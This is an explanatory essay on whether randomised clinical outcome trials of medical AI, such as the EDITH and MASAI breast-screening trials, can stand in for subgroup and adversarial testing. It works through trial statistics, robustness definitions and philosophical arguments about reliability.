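# Can clinical outcome trials replace adversarial and subgroup testing of AI?

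## Patient outcomes, subgroup results and adversarial tests: what each measures

Medical AI systems help clinicians detect disease, predict it or choose a treatment. Many read images, such as X-rays, photographs of the retina or colonoscopy video. Three kinds of evidence can help show whether such a system works. An outcome trial compares what happens to patients with and without the system. Subgroup testing measures results separately in groups defined by, for example, ethnicity, age, hospital or scanner. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the system fail. How far one kind of evidence can replace another matters to hospitals and to anyone who would certify general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, which aren't built for one task or setting.

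Breast screening will serve as a running example. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, or at some centres whenever either reader wants a recall, the case goes to arbitration. Readers are scarce, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* suggests that software could help by replacing one reader, advising the readers, or sorting out the low-risk mammograms beforehand.

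### Scores, thresholds and errors

The software gives each mammogram a score and flags those that score above the operating threshold. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom it flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. Both kinds of error hurt people. A missed cancer may surface between screening rounds as an "interval cancer", while a false alarm can bring anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cancers but increases false alarms.

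In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women screened by five NHS services in 2015 and 2016. Using 39 months of follow-up, they identified 2,001 women with cancer. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The system flagged roughly 1,080 of the cancers and the reader roughly 870, but the system also flagged about 1,000 more healthy women.

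Any accuracy figure for a medical AI depends on choices such as which cancers to count. The system that beat a specialist had a sensitivity of 54% when Kelly and colleagues included cancers that came to light only in the following three years, some of which may have been invisible or absent on the day of the X-ray. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the same software reached 91.3% on the same images.

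### The average effect

None of these figures describes what happens to a woman because the software read her mammogram. For that, let Y be some outcome for one woman: 1 if she dies of breast cancer within ten years, for instance, and 0 if she does not. The average effect of the AI is

T = E[Y with AI − Y without AI]

where E means the average over everyone in the trial. (With deaths as the outcome, a good T is a negative one.) Nobody can observe both halves of the bracket for the same woman, since she gets one kind of reading or the other. Randomisation gets round this. If chance alone decides who gets the AI, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, and the difference between their results estimates T.

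A British trial named EDITH is testing AI in breast cancer screening. It launched in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is designed to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three arrangements, according to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). In the first, two humans read every mammogram, as they do now. In the second, a human reads each mammogram first and the AI reads it second. In the third, the AI scores the mammograms first, then one human reads those scored as low risk and two humans read the rest.

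T depends on the whole arrangement of people and machine, not just the software, so the same program could produce one T as a second reader and another as a sorter. EDITH also allots one approved AI product to each centre, so its main comparisons average over several products. The analysis keeps every woman in the group she was randomly assigned to, including women with breast implants whose mammograms the AI cannot read. That is the right way to learn how adopting AI would affect a screening programme, but the trial could produce a respectable T even if one product was weak or the software did nothing for some group of women.

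Investigators must also choose Y. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, uses "clinical outcome" only for how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of such an outcome because researchers expect it to predict that outcome. EDITH's two primary endpoints are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. Its investigators would count one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women (T = 0.001) as clinically meaningful and accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

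Cancer detection is a surrogate for patient outcomes. Finding more cancers helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. EDITH will count interval cancers after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening, but its registered outcomes do not include deaths from breast cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that these deaths were not an endpoint in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, either.

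### Groups and worst cases

T_g is the same average effect taken only over the members of group g. The overall T is the average of the T_g, each weighted by the group's share of the trial. The term "subgroup testing" is used to mean either measuring T_g, which requires a trial, or measuring performance in the group, such as sensitivity among women over 65, which requires only labelled images.

Kelly and colleagues compared the software's performance with the first reader's by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and saw no notable disparities. But for women in one decile of the deprivation index and women of mixed ethnicity, the software failed the study's test that its sensitivity was no more than five percentage points below the reader's. The mixed-ethnicity group had 1,132 women. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole dataset, about 20 had it, and one more missed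 cancer would lower the software's sensitivity by about five points. Even with nearly 116,000 women, the study was too small to show whether the software met the standard for this group.

Adversarial testing drops averages altogether. Let S be a stated set of inputs and L(x) the size of the system's error on input x. The quantity of interest is

W = the largest L(x) for any x in S

S might contain every real mammogram in an archive, or every version of one mammogram that differs from the original by noise too faint for a radiologist to see. The tester searches S for the input that does the most damage. W does not depend on how often that input would occur in a clinic. A search that finds a missed cancer proves that the failure exists, but one that finds none rules out such failures in S only if it covered all of S. A stress test is more limited and repeats a measurement under altered conditions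 fixed in advance, such as with one of the four standard X-ray views missing.

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on the choice of S. A tester who allows any image will always find a failure, but an uninteresting one. One sensible limit is the system's intended use, meaning the task, patients, users and setting for which a regulator authorised it, although an attacker has no reason to respect it.

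### Robustness

People often call a system "robust" without saying to what. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, two philosophers of science, argue that the word has no definite meaning until the speaker fills in four blanks. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable. The *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how much movement in the target is acceptable. A target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with Q for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

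for every m in D, distance(Q, Q when M is set to m) ≤ α

The phrase "set to" matters because the definition is causal. It describes what would happen to Q if somebody changed M and left everything else alone.

The mammography study supplies a worked case. Take the recall rate as the target and the X-ray machine as the modifier. Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent performance across three manufacturers. Within one manufacturer's range, though, the software recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the recall rate is robust if the domain contains only the older model and fails as soon as the newer one enters. With a tolerance of five points it passes again. (Strictly, these were different women on different machines, so part of the gap may come from who attended where. A true intervention would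 image the same women twice.)

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or validated a system and those it is used on. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish natural shifts from adversarial ones. Natural shifts include new cameras, different lighting and a changing mix of patients. In an adversarial shift, somebody alters the inputs to make the model err, for instance by adding imperceptible noise to a photograph of a mole so that the software misclassifies it as malignant.

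A new scanner and an adversarial attack both fit the same definition, with the deployment data as the modifier. A hospital buys a scanner for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses, and past purchases give some idea of what it will buy next. An attacker chooses a change because the model fails on it, so the rarity of that input in past data doesn't show that it is unlikely in future. Attacks also need not be obvious. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* contrasts sticker-like patches, which people spot easily, with wholly machine-generated images.

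Freiesleben and Grote also point out that robustness treats every scenario in the domain equally, whereas estimates of uncertainty weight scenarios by their probability. One bad scenario, however unlikely, is therefore enough to make a model non-robust, but a disastrous, improbable scenario may hardly change an uncertainty estimate. T is like an uncertainty estimate in this respect, because it weights each situation by how often it occurred among the enrolled patients.

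Robustness is stability relative to a starting point, so a model can be robust and still perform badly. For example, software that never flagged anyone would have the same recall rate, zero, on every scanner. Freiesleben and Grote accept that analysing robustness makes sense only for a model that already performs well under its original conditions.

### Three ways to "pass a trial"

Companies and newspapers can mean any of three quite different achievements when they report that a medical AI has passed a clinical trial.

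The weakest evidence is accuracy on stored data, like the result on 115,973 old mammograms. Such studies are comparatively cheap and can be very large. But Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the statistical guarantee behind a test score covers only new cases from the same distribution, and only if the developers did not use the test data to choose the model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, put the typical AUC of AI mammography systems at 0.89. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96.

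Stored data also cannot show what a flag would have led to. Google's software flagged a quarter of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, and all of these count towards its sensitivity, but it marked the actual lesion in only 58% of them. In the other cases, a recall might have found the tumour anyway, or the clinic might have examined the wrong spot and sent the woman home.

Accuracy in a prospective study, where the system reads new cases as they arrive, is a stronger result. Kelly and colleagues ran such a study on 9,266 women at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting the software's readings affect anyone's care. The operating threshold, which they had set using data from 2016, was badly off. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively. After about two weeks,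 the team adjusted the threshold to suit the local data, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 both before and after the move to live use, so the software still ranked the mammograms well, but the threshold was wrong. A good AUC on stored images could not have revealed this fault. The live sample included only 73 cancers, so the study provides little evidence about sensitivity.

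The third achievement is better outcomes for patients, which few authorised AI devices have shown. It requires people to act on the software's output, and accuracy can be lost at that step. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial using written cases, but it shows that clinicians can have access to a more accurate model and hardly improve.

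EDITH's organisers distinguish between how accurate the AI is and whether it helps experts. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that tests before the trial found the AI as accurate as a human expert at detecting cancer in a mammogram. It says the trial will test whether NHS experts do better with the AI than without it.

From here on, "good T" means a benefit in the third sense, with the endpoint named wherever it is a surrogate. The remaining questions are whether a good T in a trial implies that the system does well in each group and on its worst inputs, and whether doing well on both implies a good T.

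## The argument that good patient outcomes are enough

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that patients do better when their doctors use an AI system. Someone then discovers that the system misreads images from an old scanner, or that faint noise can make it miss a tumour. A defender of the trial can reply that hospitals needn't worry, because any serious weakness would have harmed some of the patients in the trial, and the result would already include that harm. On this view, a weakness that harmed none of them doesn't matter.

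Some simple arithmetic supports this reply. T is a weighted average over kinds of case, just as it is over groups of patients. The kinds might be ordinary images, images from old scanners and images with an odd sort of noise. Let p_k be the share of cases that are of kind k, and T_k the average effect of the AI on those cases. Then

T = p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + p₃T₃ + …

An outcome trial measures the total harm across all kinds of case, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The investigators don't need to know which kinds exist or why the system fails on some of them. An adversarial tester finds a kind of case on which the system does badly, but doesn't learn how often that kind occurs in practice. If it never occurs, the failure adds nothing to the total, and if it is very rare, the failure adds little unless the harm is enormous.

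The argument works only if the p_k and T_k in ordinary use match those in the trial. Its defenders can point out that doctors routinely make the same assumption about drugs.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with drugs in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer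 and died at a higher rate than the control group.

London concludes that hospitals should not reject an accurate AI system just because nobody can explain its outputs. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this an argument from consistency. On this argument, medicine should hold AI to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions, and it doesn't require those to have a known mechanism. Grote labels London an "outcome reliabilist", someone who trusts a system because of its tested results.

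London argues against demanding explanations, not for one kind of test over another, so that label doesn't put him on the side of the defender above. He asks for both an outcome trial and something close to stress testing. He wants developers to look for the conditions a system needs to stay accurate, and to validate it on multiple datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics. Before deployment, a prospective trial should compare the system with standard care on endpoints that matter to patients. Afterwards, hospitals should keep auditing it as clinical practice changes. He also wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

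One of London's examples shows why the confinement matters. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than rival models, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals typically admitted those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. London defends the prediction as correct for patients who receive standard treatment. But if a hospital used the score to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would lose the care that made the score correct, and the software would be dangerous despite its accuracy on past patients.

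### Trust in a reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) also defends systems that nobody can explain. Under its "computational reliabilism", a doctor may justifiably believe an AI's output if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. An oncologist who can't follow a program's calculation could still accept the chemotherapy dose it recommends if the program usually gets doses right.

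Durán and Jongsma use four indicators to judge whether an algorithm is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts

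They suggest adding transparency to the list. A good outcome trial would contribute to validation and to the history of implementations, but it would leave the robustness analysis undone, so their account does not support the idea that a trial makes other tests unnecessary. Their sense of robustness comes from work on computer simulations and is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's, which covers any specified change. They also observe that a system's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

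They also don't think a reliable output settles what a doctor should do. An algorithm might accurately warn when a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become infected. Both groups would be putting safety first. So two hospitals could receive the same accurate warnings and end up with different values of T.

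Grote finds the theory too vague to certify anything. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable process that was right by luck. If the unreliable process is right half the time, a system that is right 51% of the time qualifies. Grote wants the theory to specify how accurate and robust a medical AI must be before anyone calls it trustworthy.

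### Why benchmarks cannot replace trials

The most forceful claim for trials comes from the literature on language models. In *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*, Thirunavukarasu (2023) insists that "no benchmark can replace RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). The paper reviews early studies in which models answered medical exam questions or replied to patients' queries from a social media site. In one comparison, a blinded panel judged ChatGPT's replies more accurate and more empathetic than doctors' replies, but Thirunavukarasu does not accept this as evidence that patients would benefit.

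His reason is that nobody can list all the ways a deployed system might help or harm patients. The model might have weak points whose effect on patients at scale is unknown. Patients might find it harder to reach a human. Doctors might give different care after consulting a program instead of a trusted colleague. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of all these things, including those nobody thought of, whereas a benchmark covers only what its designers included.

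This is a good argument that trials are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient or that they can replace exams. Thirunavukarasu comes closer to claiming that trials are sufficient when he calls well-designed pragmatic trials, which are run under everyday conditions, the only acceptable justification for deploying such systems, provided that developers have dealt with the ethical concerns. But the unknown factors that make his case for trials also limit how far a trial's result generalizes. If investigators don't know which features of their hospitals produced the benefit, another hospital can't check whether it has those features.

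### The MASAI trial

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI is the best example for this argument. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

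The investigators checked early on that the AI was not causing radiologists to miss cancers. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group received a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

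The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, counted until the next screening round or for two years after a woman's last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, so the rate was 12% lower in the AI group.

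#### How to read a non-inferiority result

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin the investigators fix in advance. The margin was 20%, so the AI would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, lay below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI passed.

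The confidence interval also contains 1, which would mean no difference. Gommers and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the AI made no difference to interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial therefore did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the rate without AI is 1.76 per 1,000, that is between about 62 fewer and 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

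Some coverage made this less clear. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, wrote that the AI "facilitated" a 12% reduction, but also quoted the investigators' caution that the study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning it was too small to be likely to detect a modest improvement.

The result also depends on the choice of margin, and with a margin of 15% the AI would have failed on the same data. A margin is how much extra harm the investigators would risk for some other benefit, in this case a large saving of radiologists' time. A country with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a stricter margin.

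#### More cancers found

The result for sensitivity was statistically stronger, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, which is an impressive combination for a programme short of readers.

However, about two thirds of the gain in sensitivity would have appeared even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI had prevented no interval cancers, it would have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

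It is also unclear how many of the extra detections helped the women concerned. The European position paper is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer larger interval tumours with AI than without (38 against 48), and fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). But they presented these counts descriptively, and a single round of screening can't show how many of the extra cancers would have been found at the next one.

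#### How far MASAI supports the defender

The trial's totals include the consequences of any mistakes Transpara made on these women's mammograms, whatever the cause. If a quirk of the X-ray machines led the software to give some tumours a low score, the resulting interval cancers are among the 82. An adversarial tester who later demonstrated the same quirk would not change that number. The totals also include every mistake that a radiologist corrected, and a failure that radiologists always catch does no harm as long as they are still there to catch it.

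Even so, MASAI did not measure survival, which is the outcome the defender needs. Its title calls it a "screening-accuracy trial". It measured interval cancers, which are closer to what patients experience than detection rates are, but are still a surrogate for survival.

Hall lists several limits that the investigators also acknowledged. The trial used one AI product and mammography machines from one manufacturer, and it covered one round of screening at four Swedish sites. The investigators had no data on race or ethnicity, so MASAI can't show whether the benefit differed between ethnic groups, despite the trial's size. Even a trial that records ethnicity may have too few women in each group to give a clear answer. The trial also doesn't show how less experienced readers elsewhere would do with the same software.

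### What randomisation does not fix

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) accept that randomisation is necessary for an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but deny that it is sufficient, because differences between the groups can arise after random assignment.

Differences in clinicians' skill can also distort a trial's results. Genin and Grote looked at the seven randomised trials of medical AI completed by 2020. Most had many patients but few clinicians, and the five for which they give the number of clinicians had between four and eight. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and the investigators randomly pick three of the six to use the AI. There is a one-in-ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group, and an even split is impossible. Recruiting more patients would not correct this imbalance. Genin and Grote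 propose assigning patients to doctors first, then deciding at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets the AI. Investigators can then compare each doctor's results with and without it.

The benefit of an AI can also depend on the doctor's skill, a problem that better randomisation cannot remove. Genin and Grote cite a study of dermatologists who used AI to diagnose skin cancer. The less experienced ones often accepted the AI's answer even when they had been confident of a different one, and on the whole they benefited. Experienced dermatologists gained little, and in the rare cases where they abandoned a confident answer for the AI's, it tended to mislead them. Suppose that an AI improves junior doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points and senior doctors' by one. A trial in which juniors handle 80% of the cases would correctly find an average gain of 8.2 points, but a hospital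 in which they handle 20% would gain only 2.8.

Competition with the AI can also distort a trial's results. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill and died from the effort. Doctors without the AI may work unusually hard to match it, which would hide some of its benefit. Doctors with the AI may also feel they are competing and become more vigilant than in ordinary practice, or they may relax and leave the work to the AI.

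The usual safeguard is blinding, which keeps people from knowing which group they are in, but it is hard to hide an AI from the doctor using it. One colonoscopy trial tried by giving the control group a sham system that flagged bubbles and folds of tissue. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared AI assistance with deliberate distraction, which would tend to exaggerate the AI's benefit.

Even when blinding succeeds, people tend to behave differently when they know they are being observed, which is called the Hawthorne effect. If it affects both groups equally, the comparison is fair, but it describes only doctors under observation. A trial of a few weeks also describes doctors who are still learning what the software is good at. Years later, they may ignore it or rely on it too much, and junior doctors who have always had it may never become as skilled as the doctors in the original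 trial.

It is unclear how much of this applies to MASAI. It enrolled women for 20 months, so novelty is less of a worry than in a short trial. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so they must have known when they were using it. That could have made them more or less careful, and the published results don't show which. These biases are a reason to expect a somewhat different result in routine use, though they are no reason to think the trial's result is wrong.

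The defender could rightly answer that imbalances in skill call for longer and better trials, not for adversarial or subgroup testing. But Genin and Grote also want investigators to check that any improvement is stable over time, across kinds of patient and across levels of clinician experience, and to find out how the AI changed doctors' decisions. Doctors could use aspirin without similar knowledge of its mechanism because it operates inside the human body, which works in much the same way in every hospital. But an AI's benefit depends partly on who reads its output and what they do next, and both vary between hospitals.

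### How far an AI system resembles a pill

Medical software often changes, whereas aspirin from a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the aspirin tested in trials. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. When Gommers and colleagues published their results in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year.

Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 stored screening examinations from Norway, including 937 in women who had cancer. The new version was better overall, giving the top score of 10 to 778 of the cancers, compared with 732 for the old one. But while 81 cancers rose to the top score, 35 fell below it. Under MASAI's rules, each of those 35 mammograms would have had one reader instead of two.

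For many of these women, the change might have made no difference. Of the 35 cancers, 24 were interval cancers, and in 20 of those both original radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, so a second reader might not have helped. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the new version could raise detection above what MASAI achieved. However, it also gave the top score to 963 of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774, and the study could not determine how many false alarms would result in practice. Version 2.1 may well have a better T than version 1.7, but MASAI did not measure it.

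The equipment changes too. Suppose that an AI leads to 1.5 extra cancers found per 1,000 women on ordinary images, but to 3 fewer per 1,000 on images from one type of scanner. If that scanner produces 2% of the images in a trial, then

T = 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 3 = 1.41 extra cancers found per 1,000 women

This would be an excellent result, and the flaw would be almost invisible. In a hospital that takes half its images on that scanner, the same software would give

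T = 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.75

The AI does more harm than good once the scanner's share passes one third. These numbers are invented, but real systems can also be sensitive to equipment. Google's mammography software recalled a much larger share of women on one X-ray machine than on another from the same manufacturer.

Grote considers this the main weakness in the comparison with drugs. He writes that researchers often claim a drug trial's results will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial includes enough people from all the relevant groups. But an AI system's performance may drop severely in another hospital in the same city. He concedes that philosophers dispute the claim about drugs, and London notes that the patients whom doctors treat often differ from those in trials. Drugs and AI therefore differ in degree on this point. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics,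 so doctors keep monitoring resistance and do not assume that a decades-old trial still describes the bacteria in their wards.

The comparison is even weaker when someone attacks the software. Bacteria evolve without intent, but an attacker chooses inputs because the software fails on them, and so determines p_k. A trial in which nobody attacks the software can't show what such an attack would do.

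The argument is easier to defend if it is limited to hospitals that keep the trial's conditions. A hospital could keep the software at the version used in the trial, use the same type of scanner and train its readers in the same way. London's proposal to confine each system to its validated tasks takes a similar approach. But no hospital can copy every detail of four Swedish screening sites, so someone has to decide which differences are harmless. The trial's average result doesn't show this, so testers still need stress tests, which change the conditions to see whether performance changes, or subgroup tests, which compare results across scanners, hospitals and groups of patients.

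## What a trial average says about particular groups of patients

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system has its own mix of patients, including some from groups that made up only a small part of the trial. It wants to know T_g, the average effect within each group, but the trial's headline result is T, the same weighted sum as before with groups of patients in place of kinds of image. An AI can therefore do serious harm to a small group and barely change T.

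### Harm inside a good average

Imagine a trial with 60,000 participants, half of them treated with the help of an AI. Some adverse event, such as an emergency admission, happens to 5.0% of patients without the AI and 4.5% with it, so T is −0.5 percentage points. But in one group, which makes up 2% of participants, the AI raises the rate from 5% to 7%. The effect on everyone else follows from the sum:

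−0.5 = 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × T_rest, so T_rest = −0.55

| | People in each arm | Events without AI | Events with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small group | 600 | 30 | 42 |
| Everyone else | 29,400 | 1,470 | 1,308 |
| Whole trial | 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,350 |

The AI prevents 162 events among the majority and causes 12 in the small group. Whether the investigators would notice those 12 depends on the trial's power, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To work it out, start with the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the whole trial it is

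√(0.05 × 0.95/30,000 + 0.045 × 0.955/30,000) = 0.174 percentage points

The true effect of 0.5 points is 2.88 standard errors from zero. By the usual convention, an estimate counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the trial misses the effect only if bad luck pulls the estimate down by more than 0.92 standard errors. That happens about 18% of the time, which leaves a power of 82%. For the small group, the standard error is

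√(0.05 × 0.95/600 + 0.07 × 0.93/600) = 1.37 percentage points

The harm of 2 points is only 1.46 standard errors from zero, so the estimate must exceed the true harm by half a standard error to be significant. The chance of that is 31%. In the other 69% of trials, the investigators could truthfully report no significant harm in a group whose risk had risen by 40%. In about 7% of all trials, the group would even appear to benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting this harm, the trial would need about 4,400 people from the group, or 220,000 participants in all if the group remained 2% of the total.

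The average alone sets no useful limit on the harm to the small group. Every member of that group could suffer the adverse event, and T would still be −0.5 if the rate among everyone else fell from 5% to about 2.6%. Harm on that scale would be obvious in the group's own results, but only if someone examined them separately.

### Comparing one half of the patients with the other

Large groups are also harder to compare than most people expect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). (An interaction, in this setting, is a difference in effect between groups.) Suppose N people enter a trial, half get the treatment, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from person to person. T is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 people, so its standard error is

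√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now split the participants into equal halves, a and b. The difference T_a − T_b involves four averages, each taken over N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in treatment effect between two equal halves of a trial is twice that of the average effect, T. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people. A trial therefore needs four times the sample to detect a difference between the halves as large as T as it needs to detect T itself, and sixteen times the sample to detect a difference half that size.

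In the imaginary trial, a difference of T between two halves of the patients would mean that the AI prevents 0.75 events per 100 people in one half and 0.25 in the other. A difference half that size would mean 0.625 and 0.375. Gelman treats the smaller difference as a sensible default for a treatment whose effect is fairly stable, but this is an assumption. If one half gets all the benefit and the other none, the difference is 2T, and the original sample is large enough to detect it. A trial is therefore reasonably good at showing that an AI does nothing for half its patients. Smaller groups require much larger samples. If a group makes up a share p of the patients, detecting a difference of T between it and the rest takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times the original sample, which is 4 times for an equal split and 51 times for a group of 2%.

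A trial with 80% power to detect its average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference between subgroups half that size. The few estimates that reach significance under these conditions are the most likely to make the news, but according to Gelman they overstate the true difference more than threefold on average.

### Testing many groups

Checking more groups can catch harm that would otherwise be missed, but it also produces more false findings. If an AI has the same effect on everyone and investigators run 20 independent tests for differences between groups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

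Investigators can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would have to reach 0.25%. In the imaginary trial, that would cut the chance of detecting the harm in the small group from 31% to about 6%. With a fixed number of patients, reducing false alarms about groups also means missing more real harm. The usual compromise is to name a few groups in advance, for stated reasons, and treat any other finding as a lead to follow up.

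Data Colada, a blog on research methods, warns that people often infer a difference between two groups because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose the AI in the imaginary trial worked equally well for men and women, and the trial enrolled equal numbers of each. The power within each sex would be 53%, so there would be about an even chance of finding a significant benefit in exactly one of them. The proper test compares the two effects directly.

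*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) uses intensive-care records to compare two models that predict death in hospital, and tests in which of 158 predefined groups their accuracy differed. In the final test data, which covered about 50,000 admissions, only nine groups had clear gaps after correction for the number of tests. Only one of those, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for adequate statistical power. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's index of vulnerability, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

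### A heart alert that reduced deaths

In one randomised trial, medical AI appears to have saved lives. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 15,965 hospital patients under 39 physicians in Taiwan. Software estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the AI group, it warned physicians about patients with a high estimated risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

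Most of the benefit in the weighted sum came from flagged patients. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the software flagged nearly 9% of patients in each group. Among those, 23% died in the control group and 16% in the AI group, so T for flagged patients was −7 percentage points. Multiplying by their share gives about −0.6 points of the overall −0.7. This result is credible for a subgroup finding. Physicians received warnings only about flagged patients, and Lin and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance. The cardiologist Eric Topol, writing in the newsletter *Ground Truths*, also gives a p-value of 0.026 for the difference in effect between flagged and unflagged patients.

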